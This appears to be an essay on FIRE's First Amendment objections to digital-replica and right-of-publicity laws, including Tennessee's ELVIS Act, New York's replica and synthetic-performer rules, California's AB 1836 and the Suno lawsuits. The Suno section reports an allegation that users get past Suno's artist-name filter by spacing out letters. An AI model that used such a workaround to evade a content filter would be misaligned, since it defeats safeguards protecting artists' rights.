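# FIRE's free-speech objections and state digital replica laws: Tennessee's ELVIS Act, New York and California

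## The right of publicity and FIRE's position on AI likenesses

The right of publicity, which exists mostly under US state law, lets people control certain uses of their name, image, likeness or voice. Legislators have been extending it since software made it easy to imitate almost anyone. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers imitated voices. New York and California have passed laws on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of an identifiable person's voice or likeness. Congress has been considering the NO FAKES Act, which would create a nationwide replica right. All of these measures limit what people may publish, so they raise questions under the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech.

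The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) is a US non-profit founded in 1999 to defend speech on university campuses. It expanded its work to free speech generally in 2022. FIRE argues that many laws on AI-made voices and likenesses would punish constitutionally protected speech.

### How the right works

*Can someone own a voice?* is FIRE's fullest account of the right of publicity, and it centres on a dispute from May 2024. The actress Scarlett Johansson, who voiced a computer in the 2013 film *Her*, accused OpenAI of appropriating her voice for Sky, one of ChatGPT's voices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that Sky was supposed to sound like Johansson, but acknowledged that he had asked her to provide a voice and that she had declined. He had also posted the word "her" on X on 13 May, the day OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a new model that could hold spoken conversations.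 OpenAI withdrew Sky, and Johansson had not sued when FIRE wrote the explainer.

According to FIRE, to win a right of publicity case, a plaintiff must show that she is identifiable, that the defendant gained a commercial advantage from using her identity, that she did not authorise the use, and that it caused her monetary harm. FIRE measures that harm by what a proper licence would have earned her. It relies mainly on the law of California and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because so many celebrities sue there.

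Two soundalike cases largely settle when a voice is "identifiable." Ford asked the singer Bette Midler to perform one of her own songs in a commercial. When she refused, Ford hired one of her backing singers and told her to imitate Midler. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Midler in *Midler v. Ford* (1988), holding that a voice alone can establish identity. Tom Waits won on similar grounds against Frito-Lay, which had used an imitation of his raspy voice to sell Doritos. Neither company had copied a recording. FIRE concludes that a voice qualifies if it is distinctive and widely known, and that hiring an imitator is no defence, so OpenAI would gain little by pointing to the actor behind Sky.

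Midler won under judge-made law, however. The Ninth Circuit held that California's publicity statute did not help her, because Ford had used another singer's voice. A singer in a state whose courts have never followed *Midler* may have no comparable protection.

A defendant can argue that the use is free expression, and courts have split on this defense. California's Supreme Court devised the transformative use test in *Comedy III v. Gary Saderup* (2001). Saderup, an artist, had sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether he had turned the comedians' likenesses into his "own expression", and whether the work's value came from something other than their fame. It ruled against him because it found that he had used his skill to produce a literal depiction.

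The Third Circuit applied a similar test in *Hart v. Electronic Arts* (2013), a suit by a college quarterback whose likeness appeared in a football video game. Players could make the quarterback do things he had never done, but the court gave this no weight because the figure on the screen still looked like him. FIRE reasons from *Hart* that OpenAI could not defend a copied voice by showing that it spoke new sentences. OpenAI's better argument would be that people paid for a service that answered them, regardless of whose voice it resembled. The reasoning applies well beyond Sky, because under this test new words in a cloned voice do not by themselves make a new work.

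Other courts ask whether the defendant's predominant purpose was to exploit the commercial value of the person's identity. FIRE attributes this predominant use test to the Eighth Circuit, but Missouri's Supreme Court framed it in a 2003 case about the comic *Spawn*, whose creator had given a mobster the name of the hockey player Tony Twist. The Rogers test, which FIRE assigns to the Fifth and Sixth Circuits, is more favourable to speakers and asks whether the likeness is artistically relevant to the work. Its name comes from Ginger Rogers's failed suit over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*. Crowell & Moring's *AI and the Right of Publicity* suggests that courts may now take guidance from *Jack Daniel's v. VIP Products* (2023), a trademark case in which the Supreme Court refused the Rogers defence to a company that had used a version of another firm's mark as its own brand.

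The Supreme Court has not chosen among these tests for publicity claims, so the same imitation may be lawful in one state and unlawful in another. FIRE says protection for expressive uses varies "wildly".

### FIRE's principles for AI laws

FIRE (2025) set out its general position in a statement at the opening of that year's legislative sessions and restated it a year later in *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026). The position starts from the principle that speech made with AI has the same protection as speech made with a printing press or a camera. FIRE's *Artificial intelligence, free speech, and the First Amendment* argues that government cannot censor a realistic painting of a person for looking realistic, and so cannot censor a deepfake on that ground alone. FIRE wants courts to apply strict scrutiny to content-based limits on such speech, under which a restriction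 survives only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

FIRE's examples of valuable deepfakes vary in how well they support its case. *Deepfakes, democracy, and the perils of regulating new communications technologies*, which FIRE last updated in October 2024, lists a fake speech by Mark Zuckerberg about his control over people's data, a TikTok page that lampoons Tom Cruise, and a malaria appeal in which David Beckham speaks nine languages. Beckham consented to the malaria film, so a law requiring consent would not restrict it. The Zuckerberg video is much better evidence because it is political commentary that its target would be unlikely to license.

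FIRE next claims that existing law already deals with most of the harm. Fraud and defamation are unlawful with or without AI. FIRE's 2025 review of pending bills, *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems*, adds appropriation to the list, defining it as using another person's name or likeness without permission "for commercial purposes". FIRE therefore concedes that a state may punish a company for cloning a singer's voice to sell crisps. The disagreement is over songs, films, satire and other expressive works.

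But the claim is weaker for voices than for fraud, because every state punishes fraud, whereas FIRE says only that "most" states recognise a right of publicity. *Midler* also shows how much can depend on whether a statute covers imitation. In 2026, FIRE wrote that where gaps truly exist, legislators may respond with something narrow, precise and "focused on actionable conduct". A statute that only made soundalike advertisements actionable would be hard to oppose on those terms.

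FIRE also holds that liability belongs to the person who commits the wrong, not to the maker of the tool. It says fraud is fraud "whether you use a pen or a keyboard". It also worries that developers who fear lawsuits over what customers make will block lawful uses along with unlawful ones. This is an example of the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech to avoid legal risk. But in its question-and-answer guide to AI, FIRE calls platform liability for generative AI an open and complicated question, and firmly opposes only "blanket liability" over what users produce.

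A lawsuit over Sky would not have tested that principle anyway, because OpenAI chose the voice and put it into its own product, which would make the company the alleged wrongdoer. The difficult case is one against a firm that sells voice-cloning software and lets its customers choose the voice.

### North Dakota's HB 1320

FIRE came closest to arguing about likeness and consent at state level over a North Dakota bill of January 2025. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1320* would have made it a class A misdemeanour to intentionally produce, possess, distribute or exhibit a deepfake without the consent of the person in it. It defined a deepfake as video, audio or a still image that someone had digitally altered or created with AI "with the intent to deceive", and that showed something that never happened. The bill did not require proof of harm or a commercial purpose,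 and it had no exception for satire, news or art.

FIRE compared the bill to a law against painting a realistic picture of a busy public park without the consent of everyone in it. It asked why the same painter should become a criminal for animating the picture with AI. FIRE added that people can already sue for defamation if a deepfake falsely shows them doing something and harms their reputation, and that laws written for one technology confuse speakers and quickly become outdated.

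The park comparison is vivid but leaves out the intent to deceive. A painter of park scenes has no such intent, and the bill would not have covered an honest AI animation of the same view. The bill's wording offered FIRE a stronger objection. It required intent to deceive only of the person who made the deepfake, while a person who later possessed or forwarded it needed only to do so intentionally. Read that way, the bill would have covered someone who reposted a fake to expose it. Aaron Terr, FIRE's director of public advocacy, had made the same complaint about state deepfake laws in general on the organisation's podcast, *So to Speak*, in October 2024.

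North Dakota legislators also had doubts. The North Dakota House Judiciary Committee's *2025 House Standing Committee Minutes* (2025) list intent to deceive and political satire among the topics discussed at the hearing. Todd Ewell, of the state commission that provides lawyers for poor defendants, took a neutral position on the bill but warned that it would have a major impact on free speech. He said that if a fake clip of Tom Cruise leaping off a house into a pool spread as a meme, possessing any copy would be a crime. North Dakota Family Alliance Legislative Action supported the bill as a protection against sexually explicit fakes, though the bill's text covered much more than that.

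The committee voted 10–0, with four members absent, to recommend rejection. The full House followed that recommendation the next day by 69 votes to 17, according to BillTrack50's *HB1320* (2025). FIRE opposed the bill, but the committee's file contains no testimony from FIRE and nothing that connects the defeat with its arguments. Much of FIRE's case against HB 1320 would not apply to a digital replica law that created a civil claim with exceptions for satire and news, although such a law would still require consent.

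### Was the right ever confined to commerce?

FIRE's objection to newer likeness laws relies on a historical claim. FIRE's 2025 criticism of the federal bill, *The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, states that publicity rights were traditionally limited to "overtly commercial contexts, such as advertising or merchandising". Inserra's 2026 commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, *NO FAKES, Real Censorship*, likewise describes a right that generally extends to celebrities, public figures and commercial speech, and links to FIRE's explainer.

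That explainer is an awkward authority for the point, because in it FIRE writes that *Comedy III* extended the right to "non-advertising contexts." FIRE credits the decision to the Ninth Circuit in that passage, though it names the correct court earlier. *Comedy III* alone weakens the premise only modestly, because Saderup was selling T-shirts and prints and FIRE's formula allows for merchandise. But the court held him liable even though it accepted that his drawing was expression.

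The football games and the *Spawn* comic are harder to classify as commercial uses. The Supreme Court held in 2011 that video games have full First Amendment protection, and comics plainly have it too, yet courts rejected the free-speech defence in both disputes. Calling a game merchandise because people buy it would make a novel merchandise too, and the word "commercial" would no longer distinguish between them.

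The Supreme Court has decided one case on the right of publicity, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). In 1972 a television reporter filmed the act of Hugo Zacchini, a professional human cannonball, at an Ohio county fair after Zacchini had asked him not to. The station showed all fifteen seconds of it on the evening news. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the First Amendment did not protect the station from Zacchini's claim for damages. The majority was concerned that people who can watch the entire act at home have less reason to pay to see it. FIRE does not discuss the case in its explainer, but lists unauthorised broadcasting of a performance among the things the right can cover.

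FIRE is wrong that the right of publicity stopped at commerce until recent bills pushed it further, but it can fairly say that publicity law has mostly left news, biography and satire alone. Plaintiffs ordinarily win in cases about advertising and merchandise, and courts that follow Rogers come close to limiting the right to those cases. Even the Ninth Circuit, which ruled for Midler, held in 2016 that an army bomb-disposal expert could not use California's right of publicity against the makers of *The Hurt Locker*, a film he said was based on him. *Zacchini* concerned the taking of a whole performance, which a satirist who puts invented words in a senator's mouth does not do. A cloned singer's "new album" is a closer call because it could compete with the singer's own records, much as the broadcast in *Zacchini* competed with the cannon act.

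### What FIRE has published on the state replica laws

Searches found no statement from FIRE that names the ELVIS Act, so any account of its position on the Tennessee law is an inference from its principles and its writing about other bills.

FIRE has said a good deal about California laws other than the replica statutes. FIRE staff spent part of that October 2024 podcast on the state's election deepfake statutes, one of which a federal judge had just blocked in *Kohls v. Bonta*. FIRE's deepfake explainer also covers the election statutes but does not mention the replica laws that California had enacted a few weeks before. The two New York bills that FIRE singled out in 2025 concerned AI content labelling and elections. FIRE may have addressed either state's replica laws elsewhere, in testimony or to the press.

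In its voice explainer, FIRE mistakenly describes New York as a state that limits the right of publicity to a person's lifetime. New York has had a post-mortem right that heirs can enforce since 2021, and the statute that created it also contains the state's rule on digital replicas of dead performers.

The most direct comment on replica laws to appear under FIRE's name came from a guest on its podcast. In the November 2024 episode *Does artificial intelligence have free speech rights?*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, said that laws on digital replicas of voice, name, image and likeness raise "some First Amendment issues". The host, FIRE's executive vice president Nico Perrino, responded by mentioning the Johansson affair and then opened the floor to questions.

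## Tennessee's ELVIS Act: parody, commentary and the makers of voice tools

After Elvis Presley died in 1977, several courts suggested that Tennessee recognised no post-mortem right of publicity for his estate to enforce, and in 1984 the legislature created one. The 1984 statute covered names, photographs and likenesses but not voices, a strange omission in a state with a large recording industry. The Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act added voices in 2024. In *Tennessee Legislature Sends Right of Publicity Bill to Governor's Desk*, the law professor Jennifer Rothman (2024) reported that both houses passed it unanimously. She welcomed the addition of voices but criticised the Act's breadth. Governor Bill Lee signed it on 21 March, and it took effect on 1 July.

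### What the Act prohibits

The Tennessee General Assembly's *Public Chapter No. 588* (2024), the enacted text, defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual", whether it is the person's actual voice or a simulation. It never mentions artificial intelligence, so a human impressionist can infringe the right as easily as a computer can. Tennessee's law therefore covers vocal imitation, which Bette Midler found California's statute did not.

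Johnny Cash's estate used the Act in this way against Coca-Cola, alleging that the company had hired a tribute singer for a college football commercial that began airing in August 2025, as Music Business Worldwide reported in *Johnny Cash estate hits Coca-Cola with ELVIS Act lawsuit over sound-alike singer*. Coca-Cola admitted that the voice was not Cash's but denied using a soundalike. According to Callahan (2026), in December 2026 the two sides agreed to end the case, so there was no verdict, despite the article's title, *Johnny Cash Estate Reaches Final Verdict With Coca-Cola in Vocal Impersonation Lawsuit*.

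The Cash dispute concerned the Act's advertising provision, which makes people liable for knowingly using someone's name, photograph, voice or likeness without consent to advertise, sell merchandise or raise funds. FIRE accepts that states may punish commercial use of this kind.

The Act's publication provision is much broader. Anyone who "publishes, performs, distributes, transmits, or otherwise makes available to the public" a person's voice or likeness is liable if they know the person did not authorise it. The provision does not require a sale, an advertisement or an attempt to deceive. The Act's definition of a voice includes the person's actual voice, so a radio station that plays a recording of a senator's speech without permission meets every element of the claim and has to rely on an exemption.

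The publication provision is narrower for pictures than for voices because the legislature kept a 1984 definition of "likeness" as "the use of an image of an individual for commercial purposes". Counsel Stack's *Tennessee Statutes* (2026) shows the same wording in the current code. Read literally, the provision covers cloned songs but not faked pictures if someone gives them away. Rothman read it as also covering names and photographs, but the enacted wording mentions only voice and likeness. Her wider complaint, that the provision could cover news reports, documentaries and films, holds for voices.

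Supporters wanted a law that went beyond advertising because they were worried about fake performances. Rothman herself concedes that the 1984 statute was too narrow to cover AI-generated performances. Fowler (2025), in *Tennessee's ELVIS Act*, calls the Act "much needed protection" for recording artists and others against unauthorised AI use of their voices. Senate Majority Leader Jack Johnson said the aim was to stop AI from threatening the "unique voices and creative content" of the state's musicians (Tennessee Governor's Office, *PHOTOS*). These are good reasons to cover a fake single, but they do not explain why the publication provision does not require the imitation to compete with the singer or fool anyone.

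### Penalties and the post-mortem term

The Act also kept a criminal penalty from the older law. Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity (2024), which marks the changes line by line, shows that an "unauthorized use as defined in subsection (a)" is still a Class A misdemeanour, which in Tennessee carries up to eleven months and twenty-nine days in jail. The legislature left that clause unchanged but rewrote subsection (a) to add the publication and tool provisions. On a plain reading, it created new crimes without debating a new criminal clause, although a defendant could argue that "use" still means only what it meant in 1984.

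In a civil case, a court can order the defendant to stop, award the plaintiff compensation for losses and the defendant's profits, and have infringing material destroyed. It can also seize the equipment used to make that material. A record company with an exclusive contract for a singer's services or recordings can sue in its own name.

The post-mortem right lasts at least ten years. After that, it ends only if someone proves that the heirs have not used the person's identity commercially for two years. The 2024 Act made this much harder to prove, because "use" now includes having on sale a recording in which the person's voice is identifiable. For a singer whose albums stay on streaming services, the right may never end. *Tennessee*, in Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity, also raises this possibility.

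### The First Amendment clause

The Act treats several uses as fair, including news and sports coverage, "comment, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", and fleeting or incidental uses. Film-makers may portray real people unless they intend the portrayal to pass as an authentic recording and it does. Advertisements for any of these works are also exempt. But these exemptions apply only "to the extent such use is protected by the First Amendment", so a parodist has to show both that the work is a parody and that the Constitution protects it.

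The 1984 statute contained no such condition. Its exemption covered only news, public affairs and sports, but a broadcaster who qualified did not need a constitutional argument. The 2024 Act gave satirists an exemption for the first time but also made the broadcasters' exemption conditional.

The case against this wording starts from the fact that the First Amendment already binds Tennessee. A court must reject a claim against a constitutionally protected parody whether or not the Act exempts parody, so the clause gives the parodist nothing new. Nobody can learn from the statute whether a particular parody is lawful, because that depends on how a judge would apply the First Amendment, and judges disagree about the test. The last premise is that people who might lose their equipment, pay damages or face a criminal charge will give up some songs that a court would have protected.

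Rothman makes the first part of this argument, predicting that the scope of the exemptions "will likely remain unclear for a long time to come". The premise about behaviour is plausible but harder to establish, because people rarely document their decisions not to post a song.

A defender of the Act can reply that the clause protects everything the Constitution protects, so a parodist with a good First Amendment defence cannot lose under the Act. Uncertainty is also not unusual. Copyright's fair use defence depends on a judge's view of the individual case too, and parody has survived despite that uncertainty.

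That reply is right about final judgments but ignores the cost of reaching one. A copyright owner must at least show that the defendant copied protected material, and a defamation plaintiff must show a damaging falsehood. A plaintiff under the publication provision needs to show only a recognisable voice, publication and knowledge that permission was lacking. An open parody meets all three conditions. Tennessee could have exempted parody outright, as it had exempted news for forty years. A judge might still give the list some independent weight, since courts try not to read statutory words as pointless, but the phrase "to the extent" makes that difficult.

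If courts applied strict scrutiny to the Act, as FIRE wants, the state would have to show that no less restrictive law would protect singers. One obvious alternative would be a law that exempts labelled parody unconditionally. But courts have usually decided publicity cases with narrower tests, such as Rogers or transformative use, so a Tennessee defendant cannot count on strict scrutiny.

### A satire song in a cloned voice

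Suppose a comedian in Nashville clones the voice of a living country star and writes a song in which the star brags about the price of concert tickets. The comedian posts it for free and labels it a parody.

The advertising provision probably does not apply. The comedian is not selling anything, and under the Act, sponsorship or paid advertising around a work does not by itself make it an advertisement. A link asking listeners to pay for the next song would be riskier, because the provision also covers soliciting donations.

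The publication provision does apply, because the voice is recognisable, the comedian has made it public, and the star did not agree. Giving the song away is no defence, since the Act applies whether or not anyone profits. The parody label makes deception less likely, but it also helps prove that the comedian knew the star had not authorised the recording.

The comedian must therefore rely on the exemption for satire and parody, which depends on the First Amendment. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, has used two different tests in cases from other states. In *Parks v. LaFace Records* (2003), the civil rights activist Rosa Parks sued over an OutKast song named after her. The court applied the Rogers test and left a jury to decide whether the title was related to the song. In *ETW v. Jireh Publishing* (2003), the court ruled for an artist who had painted Tiger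 Woods, partly because the painting transformed the golfer's likeness.

The comedian has a strong defense under *Rogers*, because the star's voice is relevant to a joke about the star. The result under the transformative use test is a little less certain. California's Supreme Court counted lampooning as a way to transform a likeness when it devised that test, and the mocking lyrics are the comedian's own expression. But a judge who followed *Hart*, the football video game case, might give the new words little weight because the voice is an exact copy. Rothman's Roadmap to the Right of Publicity also points out that recent Supreme Court decisions in trademark and copyright cases have weakened the legal basis for both tests. The comedian should probably win.

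The song is harder to defend if it mocks the governor and uses the singer's voice only because it sounds funny. The Act exempts satire as well as parody, so the song still fits the list of exempt uses, but the comedian would have more trouble explaining to a judge why it needed that voice. A sincere love song in the same voice would be harder still to defend, because it comments on nothing and the exemption for portraying real people covers only audiovisual works, not audio tracks. The singer would also have a much stronger case against the love song, because fans might listen to it instead of the singer's own records.

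The record company could sue the comedian even if the star found the parody funny, unless the star had authorised the song. The comedian could seek early dismissal under the Tennessee Public Participation Act of 2019, which covers suits over people's speech, and recover legal fees if the request succeeded. That reduces the chilling effect in state court, but federal judges have disagreed about whether they must apply such state laws.

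### Which tools the Act covers

The tool provision makes it unlawful to distribute software or another technology whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce "a particular, identifiable individual's photograph, voice, or likeness". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) summarises this as a ban on tools for making unauthorised recordings of a person's voice. The summary leaves out the words "particular, identifiable", on which most cases may depend.

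The clearest target is a model trained on one singer's recordings and released as that singer's voice. Its only function is to reproduce the voice of one identifiable person. If the distributor never sought permission, knowledge will also be easy to prove.

A general music generator may be able to imitate the same singer convincingly, but its main function is to produce songs, most of which need not sound like anyone in particular. Being able to imitate someone does not make that the software's "primary" function. A plaintiff would have to show that people mainly used the generator to imitate that person, or persuade a court to treat part of it as a separate tool.

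Voice-cloning services fall between the two. A customer uploads a sample, and the service reproduces whichever voice is on it. Cloning is the service's primary function, and every clone is of a particular person, but the service was not built around any one person. The narrower reading, which requires a tool aimed at a specific individual, gives more meaning to the word "particular". But it would leave singers with no claim under this provision against a company whose customers routinely clone them, which some legislators presumably did not intend.

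The knowledge requirement gives such a company another defence. The company must know that distributing the *voice* was unauthorised, and it often cannot tell whether a customer is copying a stranger or preserving their own voice before surgery. If a singer complained, the company would know about that singer's voice but not about anyone else's. Rothman thinks the requirement may also protect ordinary users, but cautions that courts might presume knowledge in some circumstances.

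It is also unclear whether the Act's exemptions protect toolmakers. They apply to the "use" of a voice, and distributing software is not clearly a use. If it is not, a developer who releases a model for political parody cannot invoke the parody exemption but has a good argument against criminal liability, because the misdemeanour also requires an unauthorised "use". If a court treats distribution as a use, the developer could invoke the exemption but could also face the criminal penalty.

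FIRE argues that the wrongdoer, not the maker of the tool, should answer for a wrong. FIRE has not applied this principle to the provision itself, but the principle gives developers of general tools a good objection to the broader reading, since fear of liability could lead them to block every recognisable voice, including those in parodies and licensed recordings. The principle is less persuasive for a model of one singer. FIRE compares AI to a pen, which can write any signature, but a single-singer model is closer to a rubber stamp of somebody else's signature because its distributor has chosen whose voice to copy. FIRE's stated opposition to "blanket liability" does not commit it to defending that choice.

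### Elvis Presley Enterprises v. Suno

A major test of the Act began on 6 November 2026, when Elvis Presley Enterprises and other rights holders sued Suno in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Suno's software generates songs from users' prompts. So (2026) reports in *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee's ELVIS Act* that the plaintiffs allege violations of the Act and of Tennessee's judge-made right of publicity, and also bring several copyright claims. The copyright claims cover 859 works, not all of them Presley's.

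The plaintiffs submitted nearly 50 recordings as examples of infringement. They call the voice in some of them "readily identifiable" as Presley's, a phrase that matches the Act's definition. *Elvis Presley Enterprises Takes Suno to Court Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act* (Vermeer, 2026) quotes them describing these recordings as "synthetic and unlicensed uses of Elvis' voice and likeness". They want damages, an order against further infringement, and the destruction of unauthorised copies, including those in training datasets. Separate parties who control Eminem's compositions sued Suno the same day, and *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* (Law360) reports that the two suits seek hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages. Most of that money would have to come from the copyright claims, because the ELVIS Act sets no fixed sum for each violation.

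According to *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-6-written analysis of the complaints, the plaintiffs invoke the Act's advertising, publication and tool provisions. The claim under the tool provision looks weakest. Suno's software makes music of every kind, and even 50 convincing imitations would not show that imitating Presley is its primary function. For the advertising claim, the plaintiffs would need evidence that Suno used his voice to sell something, not just that it charges for its service.

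The publication provision fits the recordings better, but it raises the question of who published them. Suno could argue that users chose to make an Elvis song and that it only supplied the tool. The plaintiffs could answer that Suno's own system generated the voice and delivered it. Suno's knowledge will also be in dispute. The company said in a statement that it does not allow prompts for specific artists' names and that it screens uploads for misuse (Henderson, 2026, *Elvis Presley estate shakes up licensing, copyright lawsuit against AI music generator*). Those filters help Suno argue that it did not knowingly provide Presley's voice, but they could count against it if the plaintiffs prove that it knew the filters were failing.

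Presley's death in 1977 should not defeat the claim. The original ten-year term ended in 1987, but his recordings are still on sale, which counts as use under the 2024 Act. The common-law claim is less secure because federal courts have held that the 1984 statute replaced Tennessee's common-law right.

No ruling in the case had been reported by early December 2026, but Suno's response to another suit shows its likely defences. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians sued Suno in August under the publicity laws of several states, including Tennessee. They accuse it of "encoding musicians' identities into its AI model", as Complete Music Update reports in *Latest Suno lawsuit accuses AI company of violating the publicity rights* (2026). Suno asked the court on 3 November to dismiss that case, arguing that the First Amendment protects using a musician's name as shorthand for a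 style, much as a producer might ask a band for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", according to Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*. Suno says its software converts artists' names into descriptions of genre, but Isbell's side says users can get past the filter by putting spaces between the letters of a name.

The style argument is a poor answer to a recording that listeners recognise as Presley's own voice, though it has free-speech appeal because musicians have always borrowed from one another and no one should own a genre. Suno may do better against the Presley estate with its other argument, that federal copyright law overrides these state claims, which would otherwise create "a shadow state law IP regime". Copyright law lets musicians imitate the sounds on an existing recording, and several courts have already rejected Tennessee publicity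 claims based on the use of copyrighted works. But the Ninth Circuit, whose precedents bind the California court, held in *Midler* that copyright does not protect a voice. The judge will also apply Ninth Circuit precedent on the First Amendment, so the first detailed reading of Tennessee's parody clause could come from a court outside Tennessee that follows different free-speech cases.

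## New York's and California's digital replica laws

New York's and California's bans on digital replicas in films and songs apply only when the imitated person is dead, so a comedian who clones a living country star would face little risk under them. Both states protect living performers mainly through advertising law and rules about contracts.

### Section 50-f in New York

*N.Y. Civil Rights Law Section 50-F* lets heirs sue over uses made up to forty years after a death. FIRE's explainer leaves this out and describes a right that ends at death. That description still fits many famous New Yorkers because, as Ochoa points out in *New York’s New Post-Mortem Right of Publicity Law Comes Into Effect*, the law covers only people who died on or after 29 May 2021, the day it took effect. Marilyn Monroe's estate, for example, gains nothing from the law, even though the Ninth Circuit in 2012 held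 the estate to its earlier position that she had been a New Yorker.

Section 50-f creates two claims. One covers commercial use of any dead New Yorker whose identity had commercial value, and it exempts books, films, songs and news. The other covers digital replicas of "deceased performers", meaning New Yorkers who regularly acted, sang, danced or played an instrument for a living. A film-maker who recreates a dead senator therefore faces no replica claim unless the senator was also a performer.

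Until December 2025, the replica claim covered only live musical performances and fictional characters in scripted audiovisual works, and only where the public was likely to think the heirs had agreed. A film-maker could avoid the claim with a conspicuous disclaimer in the credits. The replica also had to be so realistic that a reasonable observer would take it for a real performance.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S.8391 on 11 December 2025, and it took effect immediately. The marked-up bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the civil rights law* (2025), shows that legislators deleted the reasonable-observer test, the deception test and the disclaimer defence. A digital replica is now a "highly realistic electronic representation" that is "readily identifiable" as a person's voice or likeness, in a performance that the person never gave or that has been fundamentally altered. The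 law covers replicas in any audiovisual work, sound recording or live musical performance if the user knew that they were replicas and that the rights holder had not authorised them. Heirs can recover the greater of $2,000 or their losses, plus profits and possibly punitive damages. They cannot sue over anything that happened before they registered their claim with the state.

New York's removal of the disclaimer defence matters most for free speech. Under strict scrutiny, a court considers whether a less restrictive law would achieve the state's goal, and New York had such a law for four and a half years. The state could answer that a disclaimer prevents confusion but still lets a studio cast a dead star without paying and compete with the star's own films. The interest in preventing that resembles the one the Supreme Court accepted in *Zacchini*, and the argument is more convincing for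 a leading role than for a brief cameo.

The exceptions cover parody, satire, commentary, criticism, newsworthy works, documentaries, docudramas, biography and incidental uses. According to DWT's *New York State of Mind* (2026), producers may recreate a dead celebrity as that celebrity in a docudrama, but need consent to cast the celebrity in a fictional role. S.8391 also changed the exceptions for biography and for performers appearing as themselves. These used to apply "regardless of the degree of fictionalization" but now allow "some degree", which could cause trouble because nobody can say in advance how much invention that permits.

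Lawyers and lobbyists describe the law's reach differently. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA told Hochul in a letter, *Support S.8391 (Gianaris)* (2025), that the bill would require consent for replicas in expressive works. Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Kastelic, in *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images*, call the law "directed to commercial use". The union's reading is closer to the wording of the replica claim, but legislators left in place an older clause that limits liability under the whole section to uses in products, goods, services or advertising. A defendant could argue that a film is none of these, but a court would probably reject that argument because it would leave the replica claim with almost nothing to cover.

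### Labels for synthetic performers

On the same day, Hochul signed S.8420-A, which has applied to advertisements since 9 June 2026. The bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), defines a "synthetic performer" as a computer-made figure that is meant to pass for a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. Advertisers who know that an advertisement contains such a figure must disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The rule exempts audio advertisements, AI translation of a real performer, and trailers that use a synthetic performer in the same way as the film or game they promote. It also exempts the media that carry the advertisements.

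The rule protects viewers, not anyone's identity, so the state cannot defend it as a form of publicity right. The relevant FIRE objection is to compelled speech. FIRE argues that AI labels make honest speakers look deceptive and make unlabeled fakes more credible. But it accepts that government may require "uncontroversial, purely factual information" in speech that proposes a sale, to prevent consumer deception. As an example, it cites a D.C. Circuit decision that allowed the government to require country-of-origin labels on meat.

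In early 2025, before New York's advertising bill existed, FIRE complained that bills requiring labels on nearly all AI-made media were not aimed at any specific problem. New York's bill, S.8420-A, covers only advertising and requires a plain statement of fact. Hochul's office said it was needed because synthetic performers can undermine people's ability to "distill fact from fiction", as quoted in Hunton's *New York Enacts Law Regulating the Use of AI Generated "Synthetic Performers"* (2025). FIRE's reasoning therefore seems to support most of the law. The meat decision gives New York more room to require labels than FIRE suggests, because the D.C. Circuit upheld the meat labels without finding that they prevented deception. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, took a similar view in 2001 of labels on lamps containing mercury.

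The rule is harder to defend when the synthetic performer is incidental to the advertisement. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) stresses that the duty depends on the performer's presence, whether or not the advertisement misleads anyone. A fake pedestrian who walks behind a car therefore requires a label, just as a fake customer who praises the car does. Buyers have good reason to want to know about the customer, but little reason to want to know about the pedestrian. FIRE could object to labeling the pedestrian without withdrawing its concession. California's version, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, mostly avoids the problem by requiring a label only when an advertisement "prominently" includes a synthetic performer, according to CalMatters' *SB 1050* (2026). At the end of August, Croke Fairchild knew of no major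 lawsuit against New York's rule.

### California's ban on replicas of the dead

California has had a post-mortem right since 1984, but its statute exempted films, books, plays and songs. Under AB 1836, that exemption has not covered digital replicas since 1 January 2025. The Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan (2024), who introduced the bill, called the exemption a "loophole".

In 1997 the Ninth Circuit held that California's publicity rights statute did not prevent a dance video from using Fred Astaire's image. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2024) recounts that legislators responded in 1999 by rewriting the law, deliberately requiring consent for merchandise but not for art and entertainment. FIRE's claim that publicity rights traditionally covered only commercial uses is too broad as a history of court rulings, but it fairly describes this statute before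 2025.

The California Legislature's *AB-1836 Use of likeness* (2024) requires anyone who produces, distributes or makes available a dead person's digital replica in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording to get the heirs' consent. Those who don't owe the rights holder $10,000 or actual damages, whichever is greater. The right lasts seventy years and covers anyone whose identity had commercial value, so politicians and athletes may qualify as well as performers. Unlike New York's law, California's does not require knowledge, so a festival that screened a film believing the estate had agreed could still owe the $10,000 minimum.

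A coalition of technology and business groups opposed California's AB 1836 on free-speech grounds. CCIA's *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024) called the bill "a significant departure" that could infringe on protected expression. The California Senate Judiciary Committee conceded that the case law was "at best, uncertain".

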